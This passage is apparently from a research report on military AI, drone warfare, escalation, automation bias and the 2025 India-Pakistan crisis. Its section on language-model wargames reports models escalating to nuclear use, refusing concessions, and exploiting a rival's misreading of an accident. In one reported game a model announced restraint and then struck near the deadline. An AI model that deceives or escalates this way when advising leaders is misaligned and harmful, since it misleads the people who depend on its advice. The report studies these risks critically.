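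Unequal access to the best models also affects whether AI helps the defender or the attacker. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models trailed the best closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later put the lag at about four months. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, but a state gets that time only if its engineers may use the closed models. Without access, it faces neighbours that can use them at once and, soon afterwards, anyone who can download a model with similar abilities.

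Hacking also differs from drone warfare when both sides have the technology. Drones on both sides make the ground between two armies hard to cross, but two states with hacking models can break into each other's networks if neither has fixed the flaws in its own. If each fears that the other will blind its air defences first, both have more reason to strike early.

### When defence has the advantage

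On land, military AI favours the defender most when the attacker has to move in the open, the defender can stay hidden, and the defender's drones, jammers and air defences are ready before the fighting starts. Armenia in 2020 and Russia in Kursk neither kept their forces hidden nor had these systems ready in time. Geography also matters, because an invader crossing a strait is exposed for hours, while one attacking over a short border may reach its objective before the defender reacts. In cyberspace, the defender has the advantage only if it can test and repair its own networks faster than its rivals can search them, which most states probably can't do yet.

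What a middle power buys matters more than whether it has access to AI. A fleet of TB2 drones does little to stop an invasion by a neighbour with good air defences, but it can threaten a neighbour without them. Jammers, short-range attack drones, well-trained crews and air defences that share data do more to stop an invasion, though an attacker can use all of these too. Calcara and colleagues suggest that an outside power can rebalance a war in which drones are widely used by giving its local ally air defences, jammers and skilled people. Armenia received some of that equipment, but only after Azerbaijan had destroyed most of what the equipment was supposed to support.

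## Do uncrewed weapons limit escalation or make clashes more common?

Azerbaijan and Ukraine used drones in open war. Rival states also fly drones near and across each other's borders in peacetime, and the worry is that a single incident will start a war neither government planned.

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, hit a Turkish supply convoy, sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions against Turkey.

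*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses these incidents to introduce a theory of "remote-controlled restraint", which holds that leaders retaliate less when their state loses a machine instead of people, because they feel less anger and see less need to weaken the enemy's forces. The incidents are fairly comparable because they involve the same two countries only weeks apart. But the jet was also worth far more than the drone, and Russia could more easily disown an aircraft without a pilot.

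In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth $130 million. That is more than most fighter jets, so cost does not explain the American response. President Trump pointed out that nobody was in the drone, and said that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack, but it also came close to bombing Iran. Trump said he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him that about 150 people would die.

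### The wargame

Real incidents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew, so Lin-Greenberg ran a wargame in which the presence of a crew was the main difference. In late 2017, 28 people with military experience played it at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). He randomly assigned them to seven teams, each acting as a planning cell at an American air operations centre.

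In the scenario, a fictional American ally, Dakastan, is in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three were told that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan.

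All three teams that lost a crew proposed attacking Katunian forces or bases, and two would also have sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed an attack. One moved its flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shooting. Another threatened sanctions, added fighter escorts and warned that it would answer the next attack with force. The third raised the alert level and sent another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force near the disputed area.

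The discussions also differed in tone. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said the gloves were off. But the drone teams still took the loss seriously, because they feared that doing nothing would invite further attacks.

The sample was only seven teams, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft attacked, and none of the four that lost an uncrewed one did. If three teams were going to attack whichever kind of aircraft they lost, there was a one in 35 chance that random assignment would give the crewed aircraft to exactly those three. The larger problem is that the crew died in the crewed scenario, so the game can't show whether the teams were responding to the deaths or to the aircraft having a crew.

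Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers to separate the effect of a pilot's death from the effect of having a pilot aboard. Some officers read that the pilot had survived, and on average they still wanted a stronger response than officers who read about a drone. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019), the dissertation behind the article, gives detailed figures for an earlier sample of 78 officers.

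| What the rival shot down | Officers who chose a show of force or an airstrike | Officers who chose an airstrike |
|---|---|---|
| A drone | 37% | 21% |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% |
| A crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% |

Each row represents only about 20 officers, so the order of the two middle rows means little. The gap between the first and last rows is more reliable, because a survey of 1,609 members of the American public found the same pattern. About 20 per cent wanted a military response to the loss of a drone, and 47 per cent wanted one when the pilot died. Restraint after the loss of a drone is only a tendency, since one officer in five would still have bombed the missile site.

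### More missions and more shooting

Having no crew to lose also makes it easier to start a confrontation. In the same dissertation, Lin-Greenberg asked the 78 officers whether they would attack a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. Every officer read that the attacking force had a 50 per cent chance of coming under fire and a moderate chance of success. Of those offered a drone, 63 per cent would have launched the mission, compared with 31 per cent of those offered a crewed bomber and 8 per cent of those offered ground troops.

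The officers were also more willing to shoot at drones. When an armed Iranian drone approached a coalition base, 51 per cent would have shot it down. Only 10 per cent would have shot down a crewed attack jet doing the same thing, and most of the others wanted fighters to intercept it. One officer explained that destroying a drone sends a message without killing anyone.

Iran and Pakistan behaved in much this way in 2017. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely sent them into Pakistani airspace. That year it sent in drones several times. Pakistan shot one down in June, although it had avoided shooting down crewed aircraft that intruded. Iran made no public comment. Only a month earlier, after militants based in Pakistan had attacked Iranian security forces, Iranian officials had threatened to strike Pakistani territory.

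Foeke Postma and Wim Zwijnenburg of the Dutch peace organisation PAX concluded in 2018 that drones lower the threshold for using force on both sides, ExecutiveGov reported. In Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics*, the political scientist Jason Lyall goes further, arguing that cheap drones, combined with armour and artillery, tempt new owners to seize territory or restart frozen conflicts. Azerbaijan did both in 2020. Lyall's argument concerns states that want a war, and restraint after the loss of a drone does not stop such states.

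The evidence that voters prefer drone missions is weaker. When Lin-Greenberg gave the chemical weapons scenario to 303 members of the American public, their support did not clearly depend on which force would carry out the attack. McDonald and Walsh (2020) also found no difference in support between drone strikes and ground troops. FORRT's database of replication studies lists this result, under *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, as a failure to replicate an earlier finding. Drones probably make force more tempting mainly to the people who plan and order missions.

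### Do the two effects cancel out?

Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make confrontations more frequent but less likely to escalate. The book gives three reasons why escalation is less likely: states show restraint after losing a drone, drones gather intelligence that can head off a larger clash, and a drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour. In an MIT News interview, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg said that drones do not prevent war, and that leaders who see them as cheap may get into more confrontations.

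Alnajar, who reviewed the book, objects that it describes clashes as more frequent but less escalatory without concluding whether total violence rises or falls.

| Incidents per year | Chance that each one escalates | Expected escalations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with crewed aircraft | 10% | 1.0 |
| 40 with drones | 2% | 0.8 |
| 50 with drones | 2% | 1.0 |
| 60 with drones | 2% | 1.2 |

A drone incident in this example is a fifth as likely to escalate as a crewed one, so switching to drones reduces the danger only if the number of incidents rises less than fivefold. The example also assumes that drones replace crewed flights. If the ten crewed incidents continue alongside the 40 with drones, the expected number of escalations rises from 1 to 1.8.

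Nobody has measured these numbers for a real rivalry, but surveys give a rough idea of how the effects combine. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey by its publisher, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS asked 259 Americans whether, in a territorial dispute, they would send an aircraft into the disputed area, shoot down a rival's aircraft there, and, if they lost their own, shoot down the next one the rival sent. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

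An incident escalates only if one side sends an aircraft, the other shoots it down and the first then retaliates. Multiplying the shares of people who approve of each step gives a crude estimate of how often that would happen. The table shows this estimate for the CNAS survey and for Lin-Greenberg's 78 officers.

| Respondents and aircraft | Would send it | Would shoot it down | Would respond militarily to its loss | All three steps |
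|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, crewed | 42% | 45% | 64% | 12% |
| American public, drone | 52% | 72% | 23% | 9% |
| Officers, crewed | 31% | 10% | 81% | 3% |
| Officers, drone | 63% | 51% | 37% | 12% |

By this measure, drones cut the risk by more than a quarter among the public but raise it more than fourfold among the officers. Most of the difference comes from the middle step, the decision to shoot the aircraft down. Few officers would shoot down a crewed aircraft, so replacing it with a drone removes some protection against a shootdown and the conflict that could follow.

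The comparison is too weak to show that drones are four times as dangerous. Approval in a survey does not measure the probability that a government will act, and the officers' answers come from three unrelated scenarios, one of them an attack on a weapons plant. But the evidence for restraint does not establish that drones reduce escalation overall, and some of Lin-Greenberg's own figures suggest the opposite.

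Alnajar also points to the book's concession that drones narrow the range of settlements that two rivals would both prefer to war. In the earlier example of a disputed territory worth 100, each side's losses from war were worth 10, so two evenly matched states would both accept any split that gave each at least 40. If drones cut those losses to 2, each side would insist on at least 48, which leaves far fewer splits that both could accept. Alnajar thinks Lin-Greenberg should have weighed this before suggesting that governments reconsider their restrictions on drone exports.

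### What the historical cases add

The book's main cases are American reconnaissance during the Cold War and Israel's operations against Iran and its allies. The United States generally refused to acknowledge the drones it lost over communist countries, even when its rivals displayed the wreckage publicly. When North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States assembled a large force nearby but did not attack. Lin-Greenberg thinks the 1960 summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev would probably have gone ahead if the American spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union had been a drone. That is plausible, because the capture of its pilot, Gary Powers, made the flight impossible to deny.

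Israel's experience in February 2018 is harder to fit to the theory. In *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Woodhams and Borrie (2018) recount that Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then bombed the Iranian forces in Syria that it held responsible. During those raids, a missile brought down an Israeli F-16. The pilot survived, but Israel then destroyed more than half of Syria's air defences, according to the account Alnajar cites.

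Lin-Greenberg would expect Israel's reaction to losing a crewed jet, and would also expect Iran not to escalate after losing the drone, as happened. But Israel had already escalated by sending crewed aircraft after the drone entered its airspace. Remote-controlled restraint is mainly a theory about the state that loses a drone, and most of the wargame and survey evidence supports only its claims about that state. The state whose airspace is entered may see the drone as the start of an attack. Woodhams and Borrie point out that this state often can't tell whether the drone is armed and may assume the worst.

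The contrast between responses to drones and to crewed aircraft was milder in Europe in 2025. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory, but when three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft only intercepted them. Shooting at the drones did not lead to a wider clash, though Russia also had strong reasons to avoid a war with NATO.

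### What the statistics can and cannot show

Hung (2024), in *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, tries to test statistically whether states have more disputes after they get drones. Hung studies pairs of countries that included a small state between 2000 and 2020 and finds no significant link between owning combat drones and having a crisis.

This is weak evidence that drones make no difference. Pairs without drones had a crisis in about 4 per cent of the years studied. In the main estimate, drones raise that figure by 0.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Drones could therefore have more than doubled the rate of crises or almost eliminated them. Adding the control variables also cut the sample from 3,182 yearly observations to 1,560.

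Hung's coding of ownership is a bigger problem, because a state counts as having drones only once it has used them in an armed conflict. A country that never had to fight because its drones deterred its neighbours would count as having none, although it is the kind of case that would show drones preventing conflict. The data also cover only countries that appear in a list of international crises, which leaves out many peaceful ones.

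A stronger study would date ownership from delivery and include pairs of states that never had a crisis. It would also have to account for territorial disputes, because states that have them are more likely to seek drones and would have more crises than others even if the drones had no effect. Comparing each pair's record before and after delivery would help, though a government may buy drones because it expects trouble. Most published statistical work on drones concerns terrorism and civil war, so the experiments remain the better evidence on disputes between states.

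### When drones kill, arrive in numbers or act alone

The drones lost in Lin-Greenberg's study were unarmed, and nobody died. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The drone had no pilot, but the United States still responded by bombing more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, though none in Iran. Restraint seems to depend on whether people die, so it should weaken as more states use drones for attack instead of surveillance.

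Larger drone attacks do not necessarily provoke larger responses. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones at Israel, along with cruise and ballistic missiles. Israel and its partners stopped nearly all of them, and Israel responded with a small strike near the city of Isfahan. American pressure and the limited damage from the attack both contributed to that decision. A state with poorer air defences would probably have had many more deaths to respond to, so good defences may limit escalation even after they have failed to deter an attack.

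Repeated drone losses could also make a state less willing to show restraint. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation once losses begin to affect a state's ability to fight, and thinks states with small fleets will reach that point sooner. Losing one drone weakens a fleet of six far more than a fleet of 500.

Autonomous drones also have no crew, so the main reason for restraint remains. One way autonomy could still undo this benefit is by increasing the number of incidents. If every drone needs a pilot, a state can fly only as many drones as it has pilots, but one operator might supervise dozens of autonomous drones. Incidents could then plausibly rise more than fivefold.

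Autonomous weapons could also remove the pause in which people choose restraint. The teams in the wargame had half an hour, and their members argued about what a strike might lead to. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario of two hostile swarms, software returns fire within a split second, leaving no time for such discussion. Lin-Greenberg's experiments did not include a drone that could choose its own targets, so they offer no evidence on whether restraint would survive this change. A government whose software had already returned fire could still decline to go further, but it would be deciding after both sides had suffered losses.

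Autonomous drones may also cross borders without anyone ordering it, as ordinary drones already do. In December 2017, an Indian drone crossed the disputed border with China near Sikkim after a technical failure. China accused India of invading its airspace, and diplomats settled the matter. The drone was unarmed, which made India's explanation easier to accept.

### Would middle powers show the same restraint?

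All of Lin-Greenberg's wargame teams represented the United States, which has many drones and, in the scenario, was defending someone else's territory. A middle power that loses a drone over its own disputed border may see more at stake. Research on public attitudes to drone strikes also focuses mainly on Americans (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025, *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*).

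The best available check is the CNAS survey, which also questioned 263 people in India. Like the Americans, they were significantly more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into a disputed area. But they were not significantly less willing to escalate after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft, and they were much more willing than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone. If Indians would react this way in a real crisis, drones would cause more incidents there without adding much restraint. The respondents were volunteers from an online work site, so they do not represent India as a whole, let alone its government. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to clashes across a border. India and Pakistan fought with drones in May 2025, but both have nuclear weapons, which makes it hard to tell what restrained them.

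Other results suggest that Americans are not so unusual. CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in military affairs, and the 102 who lived outside the United States answered much as the Americans did. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. That survey measured support for autonomous weapons, though, not views on how a country should respond to losing one.

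Whether a state escalates may depend as much on who makes the decision as on which country it is. CNAS found that people who had served in the military were more willing than others to escalate after the loss of a drone, but not after the loss of a crewed aircraft. In a state where officers decide how to respond to border incidents, the absence of a crew may therefore do less to limit escalation.

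Smaller states have reacted to losing drones in different ways. Iran kept quiet after losing a drone over Pakistan in 2017. In April 2025, Algeria shot down one of Mali's Turkish-made drones near the border between the two countries. Mali did not retaliate with force, but it accused Algeria of aggression, and Mali and its allies Niger and Burkina Faso recalled their ambassadors from Algeria. Algeria and Mali then closed their airspace to each other.

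## Do faster decisions and machine advice cause miscalculation?

The teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargame had half an hour to decide how to respond, and they knew what had happened. A commander who receives a warning of attack may have only a few minutes, and the warning may be false. Software could make a mistake more or less likely, depending on how it processes sensor data before the commander sees it and how the commander uses the time saved.

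### From a sensor to a decision

Suppose a radar picks up something flying fast towards the border. In an air-defence centre without AI, an operator judges what it is from its speed, height and course. Other staff check that judgement against flight plans and a second radar. Someone drafts the options, and a commander picks one.

Classification software takes over the first judgement by comparing the radar track with patterns in its training data and producing a label, often with a confidence level, such as "cruise missile, 92 per cent". A decision-support system can then match the label to the available interceptors and recommend a response. The commander sees the label and the recommendation but may not see the faint, broken track behind them. An enemy could also fool the sensor or hack the software, as Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

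Such software can greatly reduce the number of staff needed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American army corps that used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets. With 20 people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 support staff. Any of those 2,000 who handled a report had a chance to spot errors in it, even though most were not there for that purpose. Horowitz fears that early warning could also lose this human check, because a government that trusts its software completely might cut some or all of its watch officers.

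The effect on miscalculation also depends on what people do with the time saved. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways of responding to a missile that takes eight minutes to arrive.

| Minutes spent on | Staff alone | Software, with more checking | Software, with a faster response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the object | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Preparing options | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking the warning | 1 | 4 | 0 |
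| Deciding | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 3 |

The same software quadruples the time for checking in one case and eliminates checking in the other. The faster response also leaves a rival less time to explain that its missile test went off course.

In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days, and Kahn and colleagues say this helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. The Americans therefore used at least some of the time saved to strike sooner. But during a war, a delay can let a target escape, so this is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a warning in peacetime.

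An army can set rules that protect the time needed to check a warning, for example by forbidding anyone to fire until a different kind of sensor confirms it. That rule works only if the two sensors do not rely on the same software.

### Following a faulty aid

The commander is the last check in this sequence, so it matters whether people notice when software is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this with 80 students in a flight simulator, in an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

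Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight trials, 100 events required the student to press a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the map and gauges never did.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although the correct information was on the screen. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six.

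But students who had the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it. An air-defence crew using software could likewise make fewer mistakes overall and still be worse at catching the rare false alarm that could start a war.

The students underrated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. They may have relied on it simply because they were too busy to check. This casts doubt on the idea that giving crews accurate beliefs about their software would prevent mistakes, because people who underrate a system may still follow it when they shouldn't.

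A second experiment with 144 students tested several remedies. Errors did not fall when students worked in pairs, were told that they had to verify instructions, or saw the word "Verify" with each instruction. Students who had the two kinds of error explained to them beforehand followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Having a second officer watch the same screen may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to do.

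Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, even though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

More reliable software may not solve the problem, because people check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors from over-reliance with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The total number of errors can still fall. If an aid is wrong six times in 100 and its operator follows it 65 per cent of the time, about four errors get through and the operator avoids the other two. If a better aid is wrong once in 100 and its operator always follows it, only one error gets through,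 but the operator catches none.

### Is a little knowledge dangerous?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. The study surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain, most of which are middle powers on a broad definition.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

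People with the least AI background, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most.

This suggests that a short introductory course could make things worse for an army new to AI, by taking recruits who know little and are wary of AI to the level of knowledge at which people rely on it most. However, the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course. The differences are also modest, and the figures combine right and wrong advice, so they do not show whether the most knowledgeable people were better at spotting bad advice or just less willing to change their minds.

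In 2025, Kahn and colleagues looked at errors more directly by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for other differences. (The paper also gives figures of 3.9 and 9 per cent, which are lower because they include rounds with correct advice.) The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was thoroughly tested, while testing made hardly any difference to the public.

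This is encouraging, but it is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, but AI background had no significant effect on errors once the researchers controlled for West Point attendance. The cadets were also much better at the task itself. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, close to the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing. Practice scores did not statistically explain the difference in errors either. That difference may come from military training, or from the kind of person who gets into West Point. Conscripts who learn to use an imported system in a few weeks might behave more like the public.

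Better training would not help much if the problem was the army's orders. According to early reports from Gaza, operators approved Lavender's targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, the operators may have been following rules that only their commanders could have changed.

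### Early wargames between language models

Unlike the identification of an aircraft as friendly or hostile, advice on how to handle a crisis cannot be checked against a correct answer. Researchers have therefore studied what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, do when they play national leaders.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for rival nations while another model described the consequences. According to Fujimoto and Benz, all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the escalation followed no predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz also describe a 2025 study of 12 newer models, which had similar results.

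Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. They also adjusted too little for differences between opponents. Companies have since replaced the models used in both 2024 studies several times.

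### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Before acting, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its rival's move and announced what it would do, but it was free to act differently.

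Payne ran 21 games totalling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning an attack on the rival's homeland, in 76 per cent.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
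| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. It reached that level twice, both times because a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser nuclear action it had chosen. Gemini chose all-out war once.

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender. After one side took a nuclear-level action, such as a threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

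The models also misjudged each other. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it spent 18 turns mostly doing less than it had threatened, then launched a nuclear attack near the deadline. Its rival, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack.

Accidents caused further confusion, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Models sometimes took advantage of the misunderstanding instead of trying to clear it up. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now thought it was more willing to take risks, and planned to use that reputation to keep the territory it had gained.

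In the games with a deadline, a side that was behind would soon lose for good, which gave it a reason to gamble. A human leader in that position might gamble too. But the models had as much time to think as in the other games, so the results are not evidence that leaders make worse decisions when they have less time.

The rules also rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models had the results of earlier turns, which showed that restraint lost territory. The game could not end in a negotiated settlement, and in some games Claude's instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model's refusal to make concessions under these rules is therefore weak evidence about whether it would advise a real government against compromise.

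### Fewer nuclear strikes in a later test

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on a wider range of nuclear decisions. The models answered separate multiple-choice questions and played no opponent, so the test is not a replication of Payne's. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, the model advised a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. It could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total.

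Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers about crises and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance would have to be about 9 per cent per decision. The number of decisions therefore explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Payne's scoring, deadlines and aggressive opponents could plausibly explain the rest.

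The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to a question about a crisis agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the model might have answered differently, and asking several times could let them pick the answer that suited them.

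The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The rates for India and Israel were also among the lowest. These differences may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But two neighbours could buy the same model and get different advice about the same crisis.

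### Do these games predict real advice?

Tests of language models show that a model can recommend escalation, but not how often it would do so in a real headquarters. Small changes in the prompt can alter the answer. DeepSeek's model chose a nuclear option 8 percentage points more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight newer models in a game about who should control Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and much less when it stressed law and self-determination. Escalation in that game included harsh words and economic pressure as well as military moves.

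The language a model works in can affect its advice, which is a particular problem for middle powers that buy foreign models. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their questions in English, but they cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An army that works in Turkish or Korean can't assume that results from tests in English apply to it.

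The models also had nothing to lose. Neither do people in wargames, but people know what it is to be afraid of war. Payne suggests that the models' lack of fear might help explain why they used nuclear weapons so readily, but the rules of the game explain it at least as well.

The most important difference is that the models in these games made the decisions themselves. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. For them, the question is how much a model's advice changes what a person does, which Jensen and colleagues leave for future research. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people will sometimes follow bad advice even when they could check it, and a president cannot check in advance whether a threat will work. Horowitz and Kahn, though, cite research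 showing that people become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. Few leaders would launch a nuclear strike because a chatbot suggested it, but a model could more plausibly mislead them by leaving an analyst's doubts out of an intelligence summary.

### What middle powers use language models for

The best-known military AI systems in middle powers include Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which recommend targets, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine information from battlefield sensors and make recommendations. Any of these could mislead a commander, but they are not chatbots, so the wargames between language models provide little evidence about them.

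In March 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's electronic spying agency, Unit 8200, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations to answer questions about the people under surveillance. France's armed forces have an agreement with the French company Mistral for access to its language models. Neither example involves a model advising leaders on whether to escalate.

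Using AI to process language can still lead to deadly mistakes. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press about a machine translation that confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for a payment. The person checking the translation missed the error at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught it. The error could have put people who were only discussing payments on a target list.

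## What happens between nuclear-armed rivals such as India and Pakistan?

A misread signal or a stray weapon can have far worse consequences when both governments have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan are the best case to study because they fought for four days in May 2025 and, for the first time in their rivalry, both attacked with drones.

### Four days in May 2025

The most detailed early account of the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

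Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups. Seven were in or near Kashmir, where the Indian army reportedly used guided artillery and munitions delivered by drone. India hit the other two, deep in Pakistan's Punjab province, with cruise missiles and glide bombs. India called the strikes "focused, measured, and non-escalatory" and avoided military targets. Within hours Pakistan claimed to have shot down five Indian jets, a figure it later raised. Clary finds evidence for up to four.

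India said Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places in western and northern India that night. It identified one type of drone as the Songar, an armed Turkish quadcopter, and thought Pakistan was testing Indian air defences. Pakistan denied attacking.

On the morning of 8 May, India sent Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions against Pakistani air-defence radars. India said it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity", and claimed to have knocked out a radar in Lahore. Pakistan said that India had sent 25 Harops and that it had intercepted them all, according to Dawn's *Drone warfare escalates Pakistan-India conflict*. But Pakistan's spokesman admitted that one attack had injured four soldiers and damaged equipment. Pakistan had denied attacking India the night before, so Pakistanis saw India's reply as fresh aggression. Even those who believed India may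 have thought that sending drones over Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's two largest cities, was more than a matching response.

Both sides did much the same the following night. Pakistan's attack may have been larger, and India sent armed drones against four air-defence sites.

The night of 9–10 May was far more violent. India struck at least 11 sites, including the Nur Khan air base, close enough to Islamabad to wake people there. It used cruise missiles and other long-range weapons, along with drones to act as decoys and hunt for radars. India's Air Marshal A. K. Bharti said that after "relentless attacks" by Pakistani drones, India had decided to strike "where it would hurt". Pakistan sent larger attack drones, the Turkish Yiha-III, and, for the first time, fired short-range ballistic missiles at India. India acknowledged limited damage at four places. It isn't clear which side began the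 escalation that night.

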